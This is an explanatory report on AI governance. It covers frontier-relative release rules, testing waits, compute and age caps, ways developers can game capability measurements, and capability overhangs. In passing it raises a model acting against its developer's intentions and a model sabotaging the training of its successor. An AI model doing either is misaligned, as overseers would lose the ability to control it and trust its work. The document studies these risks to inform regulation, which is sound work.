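A rule based only on a model's lead over existing models can apply to weak models and miss dangerous ones. Regulators can add an absolute capability floor, below which the rule never applies, and an absolute ceiling, above which it always does.

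Suppose the index has a floor of 140 and a ceiling of 175, the threshold for a lead is four points, and the regulator goes by best estimates.

| New model's score | Baseline | Lead | Extra testing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 100 | 12 | No | Below the floor |
| 165 | 163 | 2 | No | Small lead |
| 165 | 160 | 5 | Yes | Large lead |
| 177 | 176 | 1 | Yes | Above the ceiling |

The model in the first row might come from a small company whose previous model scored 100. It is a large improvement for that company, but anyone can already use much stronger models. Without a floor, regulators would spend scarce testing time on many such models. A general index can still underrate a specialised model, so the floor needs exceptions. METR's template excludes models specially trained on chemical or biological data from the lighter treatment, whatever they score.

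The ceiling covers the case where the existing models are already dangerous. It also keeps small steps from adding up past a known level. Six releases that each improve on the last by three points raise capability by 18 points without ever crossing a four-point threshold. Failing to detect that a model has passed the ceiling could be especially harmful, so the regulator should use a cautious bound there even if the rest of the rule uses the best estimate.

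Both levels will eventually have to change, because once nearly all new models exceed both, the lead no longer affects the decision. A regulator should raise the ceiling only if there is evidence that models at that level have been safe in use, not merely because they have become common.

### A drafted rule for internal use

One proposal from November 2026 combines a lead with a floor, a waiting period and an auditor. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers should have to test a new model for a minimum period before using it inside the company. The rule would work as follows:

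- **The wait:** a legislature sets the period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Until it ends, the developer may use a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, only for safety testing. It may continue to train that checkpoint.
- **Fingerprints:** the wait begins when the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing the weights changes the code, so an auditor can check that the developer is using the version it filed without keeping a copy.
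- **Coverage:** the wait applies to a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait.
- **Floor:** families below an absolute level of capability are exempt.
- **Penalty:** a developer that says its family is exempt and later finds that it isn't pays a penalty, whose size annawang leaves open.
- **Emergency exception:** the auditor can allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newly corrected one could counter. A standards body or the legislature then confirms or cancels the permission.

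This is stricter than Amodei's waiting period, which restricts only the use of a new model to improve later ones. annawang expects the period may need to grow because some faults take longer to find in more capable models, such as faults that appear when many copies work together or when a model has a long memory. The proposal lets training continue during the wait, partly because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if they had to stop training at each one.

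The last model to complete its wait is a good baseline. A model that skips the wait doesn't become the new baseline, so small improvements add up, as they do under Anthropic's policy. But a company's first model has no such baseline, so the rule needs a substitute, such as the best public model.

The phrase "substantially more capable" leaves the most important decisions to whoever applies the rule. They must choose the measure, the size of the lead and the amount of evidence needed. They must also decide whether testers should remove safeguards and how much effort testers should put into getting the best performance from each checkpoint. A developer and an auditor could therefore run the same tests and disagree in good faith about whether the wait applies.

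The word "any" also creates a statistical problem. Suppose every checkpoint in a family has a true lead of one point and each test has a standard error of two. A single test then has a 7% chance of showing a lead above four. If the developer tests ten checkpoints and the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one such result is 50%. Shared benchmarks would make the errors similar and lower that figure, but the rule should still require a second test before applying one surprising score to the whole family.

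The penalty should be for skipping required tests or hiding results, because a penalty for every wrong claim would also punish bad luck. Even if Maple's developer tests it properly and goes by the best estimate, there is a 31% chance that the wait should have applied. When an honest estimate turns out to be wrong, the developer should only have to stop using the model and complete the wait.

### Two ways to define "substantially more capable"

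A version of the coverage clause in index points could read:

> The wait applies to a model family if any checkpoint scores more than four points higher on the named version of the index than the developer's model that most recently completed its wait. The auditor runs both models on the same benchmarks, without safeguards and with best-effort elicitation, and compares the upper 90% bound on the lead with the four-point threshold. The auditor repeats the test before applying the wait.

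A version in months could read:

> The wait applies to a model family if any checkpoint is more than three months of progress ahead of the developer's most recent model to have completed its wait. The auditor calculates the upper 90% bound on the lead in points, using the same benchmarks, safeguards and elicitation rules as above, then converts it to months by multiplying by 12 and dividing by the yearly rate of progress. Each January, the auditor sets that rate using all developers' record-setting models from the previous two years.

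If progress is 16 points a year, three months of progress equals four points and the two versions agree. At faster rates, they differ on Maple, assuming that repeated tests give the same result.

| Progress per year | Three months equals | Maple's upper bound in months | Version in points | Version in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 4 points | 4.2 | Wait | Wait |
| 24 points | 6 points | 2.8 | Wait | No wait |
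| 32 points | 8 points | 2.1 | Wait | No wait |

At 16 points a year, both versions make Maple wait. At 24 or 32, only the version in points does.

A limit in months allows a larger gain in points as progress speeds up, so a limit in points is better for catching unfamiliar models. However, a limit in points creates more work when progress is faster. Ignoring measurement error, a developer that gains 16 points a year would start a new wait every three months. At 32 points a year it would start one every six weeks, so with a 90-day wait two families would usually be waiting at once. A limit in months keeps the workload steady, so an auditor short of staff may prefer it, though hiring more testers would be safer.

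Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, used METR's data to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about five AECI points, so a typical internal model in that period would have exceeded a four-point threshold if the threshold were in AECI points and the baseline were Anthropic's best public model. Brinton recommends a simpler rule, that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. That rule needs no index, but it could push a company to release a model early so that its staff can use it.

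### Capability, compute or model age

Measured capability is only one possible trigger for slowing the development of frontier models. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, sets out several others in *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggests starting with a temporary pause, then limiting either compute or the models that companies use for research, and eventually limiting risk.

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
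|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No research use of models above a set ECI score | Measures the models themselves | Scores are uncertain |
| Compute | At least 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Auditors can count it | They must tell kinds of research apart |
| Model age | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | A date is easy to check | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
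| Assessed risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | Aims directly at the harm | Relies on contested judgements |

The capability trigger uses an index directly, and the AI Futures Project also suggests using one to adjust compute limits. The group thinks a country acting alone could maintain a fixed ceiling on capability only if the ceiling were fairly high.

The compute trigger here limits the share of a company's compute that goes to research, so it covers experiments and new training methods as well as large training runs. A fixed threshold, by contrast, is set on the amount of computation in a training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that such thresholds could stop tracking capability as developers relied more on reasoning, which uses extra computation when a model answers.

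Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how an auditor could check that share. The company logs every job on its chips, with who ran it, when, and on what data. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and people and AI models sort the jobs by whether they could improve capabilities. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor checks the figures. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Their main example on the group's blog is a 15% cap on capabilities research, compared with 64% for their illustrative company without a cap.

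A compute limit applies equally to every company, so a government would find it hard to use the limit against a company it disliked. But the AI Futures Project expects a constant limit to provide most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, and the group would rather have that time later.

An age limit becomes stricter as progress speeds up. A nine-month limit keeps research models 12 points behind the newest ones if the index rises by 16 points a year, and 24 points behind if it rises by 32. The limit also delays when a model could sabotage the training of its successor, and it would probably give the public access to models before companies use them for research. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development may accept an age limit because, if they are right, it will have little effect.

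elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps to be about as good as age limits or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, since a cap slows progress immediately and an age limit has more effect later.

A limit on assessed risk could let a company move faster when it has strong evidence of safety, and would give it a reason to choose a safer but less efficient design. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a version that halts a company only when auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. Westover compares this to braking only near the edge of a cliff, and adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*,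 likewise prefers compute caps to blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

These are mainly arguments about how to slow a company's research, and they apply only partly to release decisions. Two companies can obey the same compute cap and produce models with very different abilities, and an unreleased nine-month-old model may still be far ahead of anything the public has used. A regulator still has to measure a model's lead to decide how much testing it needs before general release. Limits on compute and age are more useful for internal research, where they work even if the index is wrong.

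### Who measures, and what happens after a later test

Measuring a model's lead shortly before general release is too late for a rule about internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for testing earlier, because a company's staff could misuse a model, the model could act against its developer's intentions, and thieves could steal its weights. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks on active testing. That was long by the standards of recent models, but it came at the end of development.

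A rule could instead require tests at fixed points. METR's template for developers behind the frontier calls for a full assessment when a model first passes one of the benchmark limits, whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last assessed model, and at least every six months. The six-month limit covers improvements from new tools and further training that the compute figure might not reflect.

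Developers know their models best and can test them most cheaply, but they also benefit when the measured lead is small. An outside auditor should therefore choose the tests in advance, see the individual scores and calculate the final figure. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside assessors have access similar to an employee's, work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Its minimum list of subjects covers the monitoring, security and alignment of models that companies use internally. A regulator could also have these assessors measure a new model's lead.

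Using several assessors would reduce the influence of any one of them. The AI Futures Project suggests averaging assessors' estimates for its proposed limit on risk, with the same weights for every company so that a company can't give most weight to the friendliest assessor. The same method would work for estimates of a model's lead over existing models.

Later tests may change the result. Suppose the regulator lets Maple through on its best estimate of three points, and three months later a larger test on new questions gives a lead of five, with a standard error of one. Each estimate should count in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so the second gets four times the weight of the first:

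combined lead = (3 × 0.25 + 5 × 1) / (0.25 + 1) = 4.6

The combined standard error is about 0.9, and the chance that Maple's true lead exceeds four points rises from 31% to 75%. Even a regulator who goes by the best estimate should now stop the release. This calculation works only if Maple hasn't changed. If new tools or further training have made it more capable, the regulator should use the new result alone.

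The rule should state in advance what the developer must do if the estimate rises. If the model is in internal use, the developer could use it only for safety testing until the wait is over. If the model is public but runs on the developer's computers, the developer could limit the dangerous uses while testers finish the extra assessment. Neither remedy works once people have downloaded the weights, so a regulator should require a smaller standard error and a more cautious bound before a developer publishes them.

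## How a frontier-relative rule can be gamed

A developer that will lose weeks of sales if its new model needs extra testing has a reason to make the model's lead look small. It can often do so without publishing a false number, because it may influence both models' scores, the choice of test and the timing of the release. The developer also wants customers to see a large lead, which motivates different tricks.

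### Many small releases

Suppose a rule requires a full review of any model that outscores the developer's previous release by more than four points. A developer whose reviewed model scores 150 could release four more, each scoring three points higher than the last. None of them would need a review, although the fourth would score 12 points higher than anything the reviewers have examined. The developer wouldn't have to slow its development to do this, because it could save several versions of one model during training and release them a few weeks apart.

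Comparing each release with the last model that had a full review closes this gap.

| Release | Score | Lead over previous release | Review? | Lead over last reviewed model | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 3 | No | 3 | No |
| 2 | 156 | 3 | No | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 159 | 3 | No | 3 | No |
| 4 | 162 | 3 | No | 6 | Yes |

In the last two columns, the second release becomes the new baseline once it passes its review. Apart from measurement error, no model can get more than four points ahead of a reviewed model without its own review, even if each release improves only slightly on the last.

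Testing the fourth release directly against the reviewed model is also more precise than adding up the four steps. If each three-point step has a standard error of two points and the errors are independent, the total has a standard error of four points, compared with two for the direct test.

The gap would reopen if a model could count as reviewed because it resembled a reviewed one. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says the European Union's Code lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the case for similarity. If an exempt model could then serve as the reference for the next one, a developer could go from 150 to 162 in four exempt steps. Only models that outsiders have tested should serve as references. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of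 the Code of Practice* adds that developers can also avoid publishing summaries for "similarly safe or safer" models, which gives them a second reason to argue that a new model is hardly different.

A regulator could spot this tactic from a company's record. Eight releases in a row with leads between 3.0 and 3.9 points would be suspicious under a four-point threshold. Reviews triggered by something other than the lead also help. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and for lighter tests at points the developer defines by time, training compute or stage of development. But developers don't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and if each release is only a small step, they can easily argue that most parts still are.

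### A careless competitor raises the frontier

Suppose the best public model scores 150, and two careful companies each have an unreleased model that scores 160. Both models lead by ten points, so the rule requires extra testing. A third company then releases a model that scores 158 and has hardly any safeguards. Both leads fall to two points, and the rule no longer requires the tests, even though the two unreleased models haven't changed.

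Under a frontier-relative rule, every company gains by letting another release first. A developer could also raise the frontier on its own by releasing a slightly weaker model in a country without the rule, then using it as the baseline for its main model. One sign of such gaming would be a rush of releases just after a careless one, by companies whose internal tests had previously shown large leads over existing models.

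The regulator can remove the reward by counting only models released with adequate safeguards. In the example, the baseline stays at 150 and both careful companies still have to do the tests. The regulator has to decide which models count, because no company has much reason to object to a lenient decision. The careless company wants the regulator to accept its safeguards, and its competitors want its model in the baseline. If someone later shows that a counted model's safeguards are easy to defeat, the regulator should stop counting it and recalculate any leads measured against it.

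Once a careful company's model passes its review, another company's equally capable model has a lead of zero over it and needs no extra tests, even if the second model's safeguards are much weaker. An exemption should therefore also require safeguards at least as strong as the first model's.

If the rule leaves out careless releases, the lead no longer measures how much a new model adds to the risk. If the careless company published its model's weights, attackers already have a model that scores 158, and keeping one that scores 160 from them may achieve little. A sensible compromise would be to ignore the careless release when deciding whether to test a new model, but consider it when deciding what restrictions to impose after the tests. The careful companies would then lose a few weeks at most if the added risk turned out to be small.

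### Choosing the tests and how to run them

A developer can also choose which results to report. Suppose a new model has a true lead of five points on each of ten tests, and each measured lead has an independent error with a standard error of two points. On average, the smallest of the ten measured leads will be about 1.9 points and the largest about 8.1. The developer could report the smallest to the regulator and advertise the largest, and both would be genuine results. The average of all ten has only about a 6% chance of falling below a four-point threshold.

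Old, easy tests are especially useful for hiding a lead. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A developer that reported only MMLU scores could show a lead of only a point or two for a model that was far ahead on harder tests.

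A developer can get the same effect by testing the new model badly and the old one well. When both models were tested with equal best-effort elicitation, the hypothetical Willow scored 17 points higher than Elm, but Willow's score with standard elicitation was six points below Elm's best-effort score. A regulator could detect this by buying ordinary customer access after the release and repeating the tests. If the results are much better than those the developer filed, the developer has to explain why.

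Developers can also make choices in the statistical analysis that affect the measured lead. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. If the new model's horizon falls by 20% and the old one's stays the same, the lead shrinks by about 1.3 months at a four-month doubling time. METR was correcting an honest error, but a developer allowed to choose its own method could look for one that shrinks the lead by a similar amount.

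Choosing the tests, settings and analysis before anyone has results prevents most of this gaming. The developer should also have to report every test it ran, including those it abandoned. Otherwise it could run 30 tests and describe 10 of them as the full set.

### Documented cases

Selective reporting also happens in practice. In April 2025, Meta advertised the high ranking of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had submitted an experimental version that differed from the one it let people download. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked much lower. Meta's announcement called the tested version experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

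Meta's choice made its model look better, as one would expect from a company trying to attract users. Outsiders have a harder time catching a developer that makes its model look weaker to avoid a rule, because they rarely see the results a company leaves out.

An error in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made the evidence look more reassuring than it was. METR found that the report had counted a missing answer as a negative one in a survey of staff about their use of Claude Opus 4.6. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests. One miscounted answer is poor evidence of manipulation, and a survey isn't a benchmark, but in a survey of 20 people, for example, one answer changes the result by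 five percentage points.

Amodei (2026) acknowledged the wider problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete.

### Training towards the test

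If a developer trains a model on tasks much like those in a test, the model's score will rise by more than its general ability. This inflates the model's lead, so a release rule can hold back a model that isn't far ahead. A company trying to avoid extra testing wants its lead to look smaller, but a high score is useful for impressing customers and investors.

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, explained how easily a developer could game METR's time-horizon measurements. During 2025, the best models' time horizons rose from about one hour to more than four, but only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours. One extra success therefore raises a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. The task descriptions were public, and many of the tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, so a developer could write or buy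 training material on those subjects.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result shows how much a few tasks could affect a model's measured horizon. The model solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled down the fitted curve. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model for them on safety grounds.

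The post argues that companies probably have reasons unrelated to METR's chart for improving their models' programming and cybersecurity skills. But it adds that the chart may be a poor guide to other abilities, because it measures the ones companies are working on.

The post also questioned the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves produce the same exponential trend, and the post's author came to think that the choice of curve probably didn't matter. The objection about the tasks was stronger, and a researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper agreed that the tasks' limited number and variety was among the main reasons people overrate time horizons.

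In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its collection and removed some flawed ones, as *METR Time Horizons* describes. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said in February that even the larger collection was nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks out of 228 that take people 16 hours or more. The best models had improved too, so METR was again short of tasks long enough to test them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to about eight or 20. If horizons double every four months, the difference between eight hours and 20 is more than five months of progress.

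The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November help measure today's models, but METR will need many tasks at each new length. It pays people at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Thirty such tasks with four attempts each would cost at least $960,000. That is a lot for a non-profit, but a large AI company could easily afford it and could be required to help pay for the tasks without seeing them.

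Training towards a test can also help a developer evade the rule later. Suppose its current model would score 150 on fresh questions but scores 156 on the regulator's test because of special training. The next model has had no such training and scores 158 on both. Its measured lead is two points instead of eight, so it avoids extra testing. The regulator can prevent this by giving both models new questions instead of relying on the old model's score.

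Another useful check is to test models on real work from outside the usual benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met its standard for an employee. Real work may require skills that the index doesn't measure, so this doesn't prove that anyone trained towards the index. But a large lead on an index would be more convincing if it also appeared on tasks like these.

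### How well the countermeasures work

Private questions make it much harder to train towards a test, but they have to pass through the computers of whoever runs the model. For its private tasks, METR runs open models only through outside hosts that agree not to keep the data. A regulator would need the same promise from developers that host their own models. Mistakes in private questions may also go unnoticed for years, because the public can't check them as it could with MMLU's. A regulator could publish each set after using it and write a new one for the next round.

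Publishing full tables of results takes little effort and guards against selective reporting, because a developer can't easily hide a large lead among 200 scores if it must publish them all. Full tables don't help if the developer tested the new model badly on every benchmark. To detect that, someone else has to run the model or inspect the logs.

Outside evaluators can check a company's evidence if they have enough access. METR could check Anthropic's survey because Anthropic gave it unpublished material. But companies can remove evidence from what they publish. GovAI explains that under Anthropic's policy, an independent third party will review a risk report on a "highly capable" model if Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Anthropic therefore decides whether its own redactions are significant enough to require a review.

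Amodei now wants legislation to include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Evaluators inside the company could see tests that were left out of the final report. In an earlier essay, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft, with mandatory technical testing. A regulator should choose the evaluators in such a system, because evaluators who rely on a developer for access have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

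A penalty deters cheating only if it costs the company more, on average, than cheating would gain:

fine > gain from cheating / chance of being caught

Suppose a company would gain $40 million by cheating to avoid a four-week delay. To deter this, the fine has to exceed $80 million if auditors catch half of all cheating, or $400 million if they catch a tenth. More frequent audits therefore allow smaller fines. The fine should not apply to honest mistakes.

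Courts could also penalize a developer whose model causes harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. A developer that kept its measured lead just below the threshold could then still have to pay for the damage. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability alone isn't enough, because it doesn't give companies the right incentives.

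Audits after release are the best check on weak testing, since the auditor can use the same product that customers use. The developer should keep an exact copy of the version it tested. Otherwise, it could blame any difference between its results and the auditor's on later updates.

### Whether absolute thresholds are harder to game

An absolute threshold depends on one model's score, so a developer gains nothing by waiting for a careless competitor to release first or by testing an old model generously. Splitting an improvement into four releases only delays when a model crosses the threshold.

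Weak testing can get a new model past both absolute and relative rules. Suppose the best existing model scores 66, and careful testing would give the new one 83. The new model would exceed an absolute threshold of 80, and its 17-point lead would exceed a relative limit of 15. If weak testing gives it only 78, its lead is 12 points and it passes both rules. A developer could also choose easy tests to shrink the lead under a relative rule, or very hard ones to keep the score below an absolute threshold.

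Companies can rewrite the thresholds they set for themselves. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that replacing the earlier policy in February 2026 broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. In April, Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for automated AI research after readers asked for clarification, and said the change didn't significantly affect the policy's substance. Clarifying a vague threshold is reasonable, but outsiders should be able to compare the two versions and check whether a model that would have crossed the old threshold falls short of the new one.

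A fixed threshold also gives little protection if the company can choose the tests later. Anthropic's current policy says the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment. That leaves roughly as much room for judgement as the phrase "significantly more capable".

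Governments have a better reason to change fixed thresholds, because these cover more models as AI improves. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they suggested updating the AI Act's compute threshold, letting companies contest their classification or using measures of capability. Each of these changes gives companies a chance to argue for weaker requirements, so under a fixed threshold some of their efforts would shift from influencing test results to influencing the wording of the law.

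## Whether holding back advanced models makes later jumps larger

A rule that delays models for being far ahead could create the large jumps it was meant to prevent. While a regulator holds one model back, its developer keeps working on the next. The best public models don't improve in the meantime, so the next model exceeds them by even more, and people eventually face a bigger change all at once. Capability that exists but nobody has released or used is called an overhang.

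Holding back a model makes the later jump larger only if development continues during the delay, no competitor releases a model more capable than those already public, and the developer leaves unreleased some of the models it built along the way.

### When a delay enlarges the jump

Suppose a developer gains two points a month on a capability index and finishes a model every two months, so each model usually scores four points more than the last. A rule delays any model by four months if it leads the best public model by more than five points. The rule doesn't delay the developer's usual models, but then the developer finishes one that scores six points more than its predecessor.

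| Finished in month | Score | Best public model at the time | Measured lead | Released in month | Public jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 156 | 150 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 160 | 150 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 164 | 156 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 168 | 160 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The public jumps are the same as without the rule, but each comes four months later. The rule now also delays ordinary models, because whenever the developer finishes one, the best public model is four months old and eight points behind. A single exceptional model has therefore delayed all its successors by four months. A two-month delay would have avoided this, because the exceptional model would have been public by the time the next one was finished, and the next one's lead would have been only four points.

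The jumps grow if the developer skips models. Suppose the regulator reviews one model at a time, and a model that scores 156 comes out in month 6. By then the developer has a model that scores 164, so it submits that one and never releases the one that scores 160. The model that scores 164 comes out in month 10, and one that scores 172 comes out in month 14. The public gets an eight-point improvement every four months instead of a four-point improvement every two months.

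public jump = points gained per month × months between the finishing dates of successive released models

This formula doesn't include the length of the delay. The delay affects the jump only if it leads the developer to release fewer models. That may well happen, because preparing an outdated model for the public takes work and brings in little money.

Setting longer delays for larger leads can make the problem worse each time. If the developer gains r points a month, the rule adds k months of delay per point of lead, and the regulator still reviews one model at a time, then

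next lead = r × k × current lead

If models improve by 2 points a month (r = 2) and each point of lead delays release by 0.75 months (k = 0.75), each lead is one and a half times the last, so a lead of 6 points grows to 9 and then 13.5. If each point delays release by only 0.25 months (k = 0.25), leads halve until they are no larger than an ordinary step. Under that milder rule, leads would also grow if progress sped up to more than four points a month.

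A regulator can mostly prevent delays from making later jumps larger by reviewing several models at once and keeping each delay shorter than the usual time between models. It could also require a developer to release the intermediate models that have passed review.

### Unreleased models, unused compute and untried methods

When companies delay general release, they mainly accumulate finished models. This kind of overhang can reach the public fastest, because a company can give millions of people access to a finished model in a day.

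Under limits on research or training, companies build up computing power instead of unreleased models. Dean and Larsen propose capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute, with most of the rest going to customers and safety research. If the cap ended, the company in their example could quickly put more than four times as much compute into capabilities research, but it would still need months to turn that compute into a better model.

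Untried methods build up when researchers keep finding better ways to train models but can't yet use them in a large training run. annawang gives this as one reason for letting training continue during a waiting period. Anthropic's November 2026 decision to postpone its next large training run by at least six weeks could have this effect, because its smaller-scale research continues.

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The debate over the pause was mostly about compute and methods. Critics argued that both would keep improving during a pause, so the first models trained afterwards would make an unusually large jump. Supporters replied that safety research would improve too. The companies didn't pause, so neither prediction was tested.

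Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, but is more sympathetic to pacing, which means adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle. Amodei also rejects a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down.

### How far internal models are ahead of public ones

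Brinton found that Anthropic's best internal model led its best public model by an average of about five AECI points from late February to late September 2026. This gap is an estimate of the company's overhang of unreleased models. It rises to 5.4 points after accounting for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable, and another variant of the calculation gives 4.5. All three figures count each internal model from the date when most employees could use it.

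Five points is about two months of progress at the recent rate of roughly 29 points a year, or four months at the earlier rate of about 15. The estimate may not be typical because it covers one company over seven months, a period that includes Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

The average also hides large changes in the lead. Claude Opus 4.7 was an ordinary step forward, but its release cut Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's public models from about eight points to four and a half. Releasing an intermediate model can therefore remove much of an overhang while the most capable model stays restricted.

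Brinton's figures show a gap, but not that holding models back made the later public jumps larger. Showing that would require comparing the size of the jumps between successive public releases with and without a delay.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap in capability to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he points out that the same delay means a larger gap when progress is faster.

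Patel also expects the delays to get longer. A public model needs safeguards, a user interface, legal checks and training in skills such as making slides, none of which a company needs for its own research. Companies may fear a political reaction if each release threatens more jobs. They may also come to care less about customers. Patel cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimated that about a third of all use of Claude is now by Anthropic itself, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year (quoted in AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*).

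Companies also have reasons not to hold models back. A new model faces the least competition in its first few months, so every week of delay costs its developer sales. A company in second place has a strong reason to release whatever it has. Patel's forecast is most plausible for a company that is clearly ahead and can afford to forgo the extra revenue.

### How much time a wait gains

Delaying general release does not by itself slow a company's research. Forecasters have instead estimated the effects of limiting research or training, but no company has yet operated under such limits long enough for anyone to check those estimates.

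| Measure | Source | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait before research use | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait before research use | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait before research use | Lifland | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait before research use | Lifland | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
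| 14-day wait before research use | Lifland | The same two milestones | About 2 and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one large training run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Dean and Larsen | An intelligence explosion | About a year |

Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people, and an intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI might speed up AI research, so their results are not independent of Lifland's.

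A 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies again to each new model. But each wait costs less than its full length, since researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the next model needs 12 months of work at the current speed, and a newly finished model would double that speed. Without a wait, the work takes six months. With a two-month wait, researchers do two months' worth at the old speed and the other ten months' worth in five months. The total is seven months, so the two-month wait has cost one month. In general, provided the work outlasts the wait,

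delay per model = length of wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

In this example, a 60-day wait delays the research by 30 days per model, or 120 days over four models in a row. If each new model made the research only 10% faster, the delay would be five or six days per model. A waiting period therefore gains the most time when each new model greatly speeds up the research.

Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits would delay dangerously capable AI by the full 84 days only if all research stopped during each wait. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of only 37 days because they assume that research continues.

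The 60-to-90-day estimate rests on assumptions that Lifland describes as generous, namely that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a real rule could miss many small improvements and gain less time. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait lasts throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has adopted the wait as an experiment.

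Anthropic's six-week training delay has such a small effect because the company's other research continues. The two-to-three-day figure is a median, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Even twice that would be less than a week.

All of Lifland's estimates depend on how much AI already contributes to research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI alone speeds up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

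Changing the assumption about how quickly AI's research judgement improves moves the forecast much more than any of these waits. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI gets better only slowly at judging whether a promising test result will be useful in the real world. The predicted date for AI that outperforms top experts is then February 2029, compared with June 2027 under the faster improvement that the AI Futures Project assumes. Under the slower forecast, each new model also helps research less, so a waiting period would probably gain less time.

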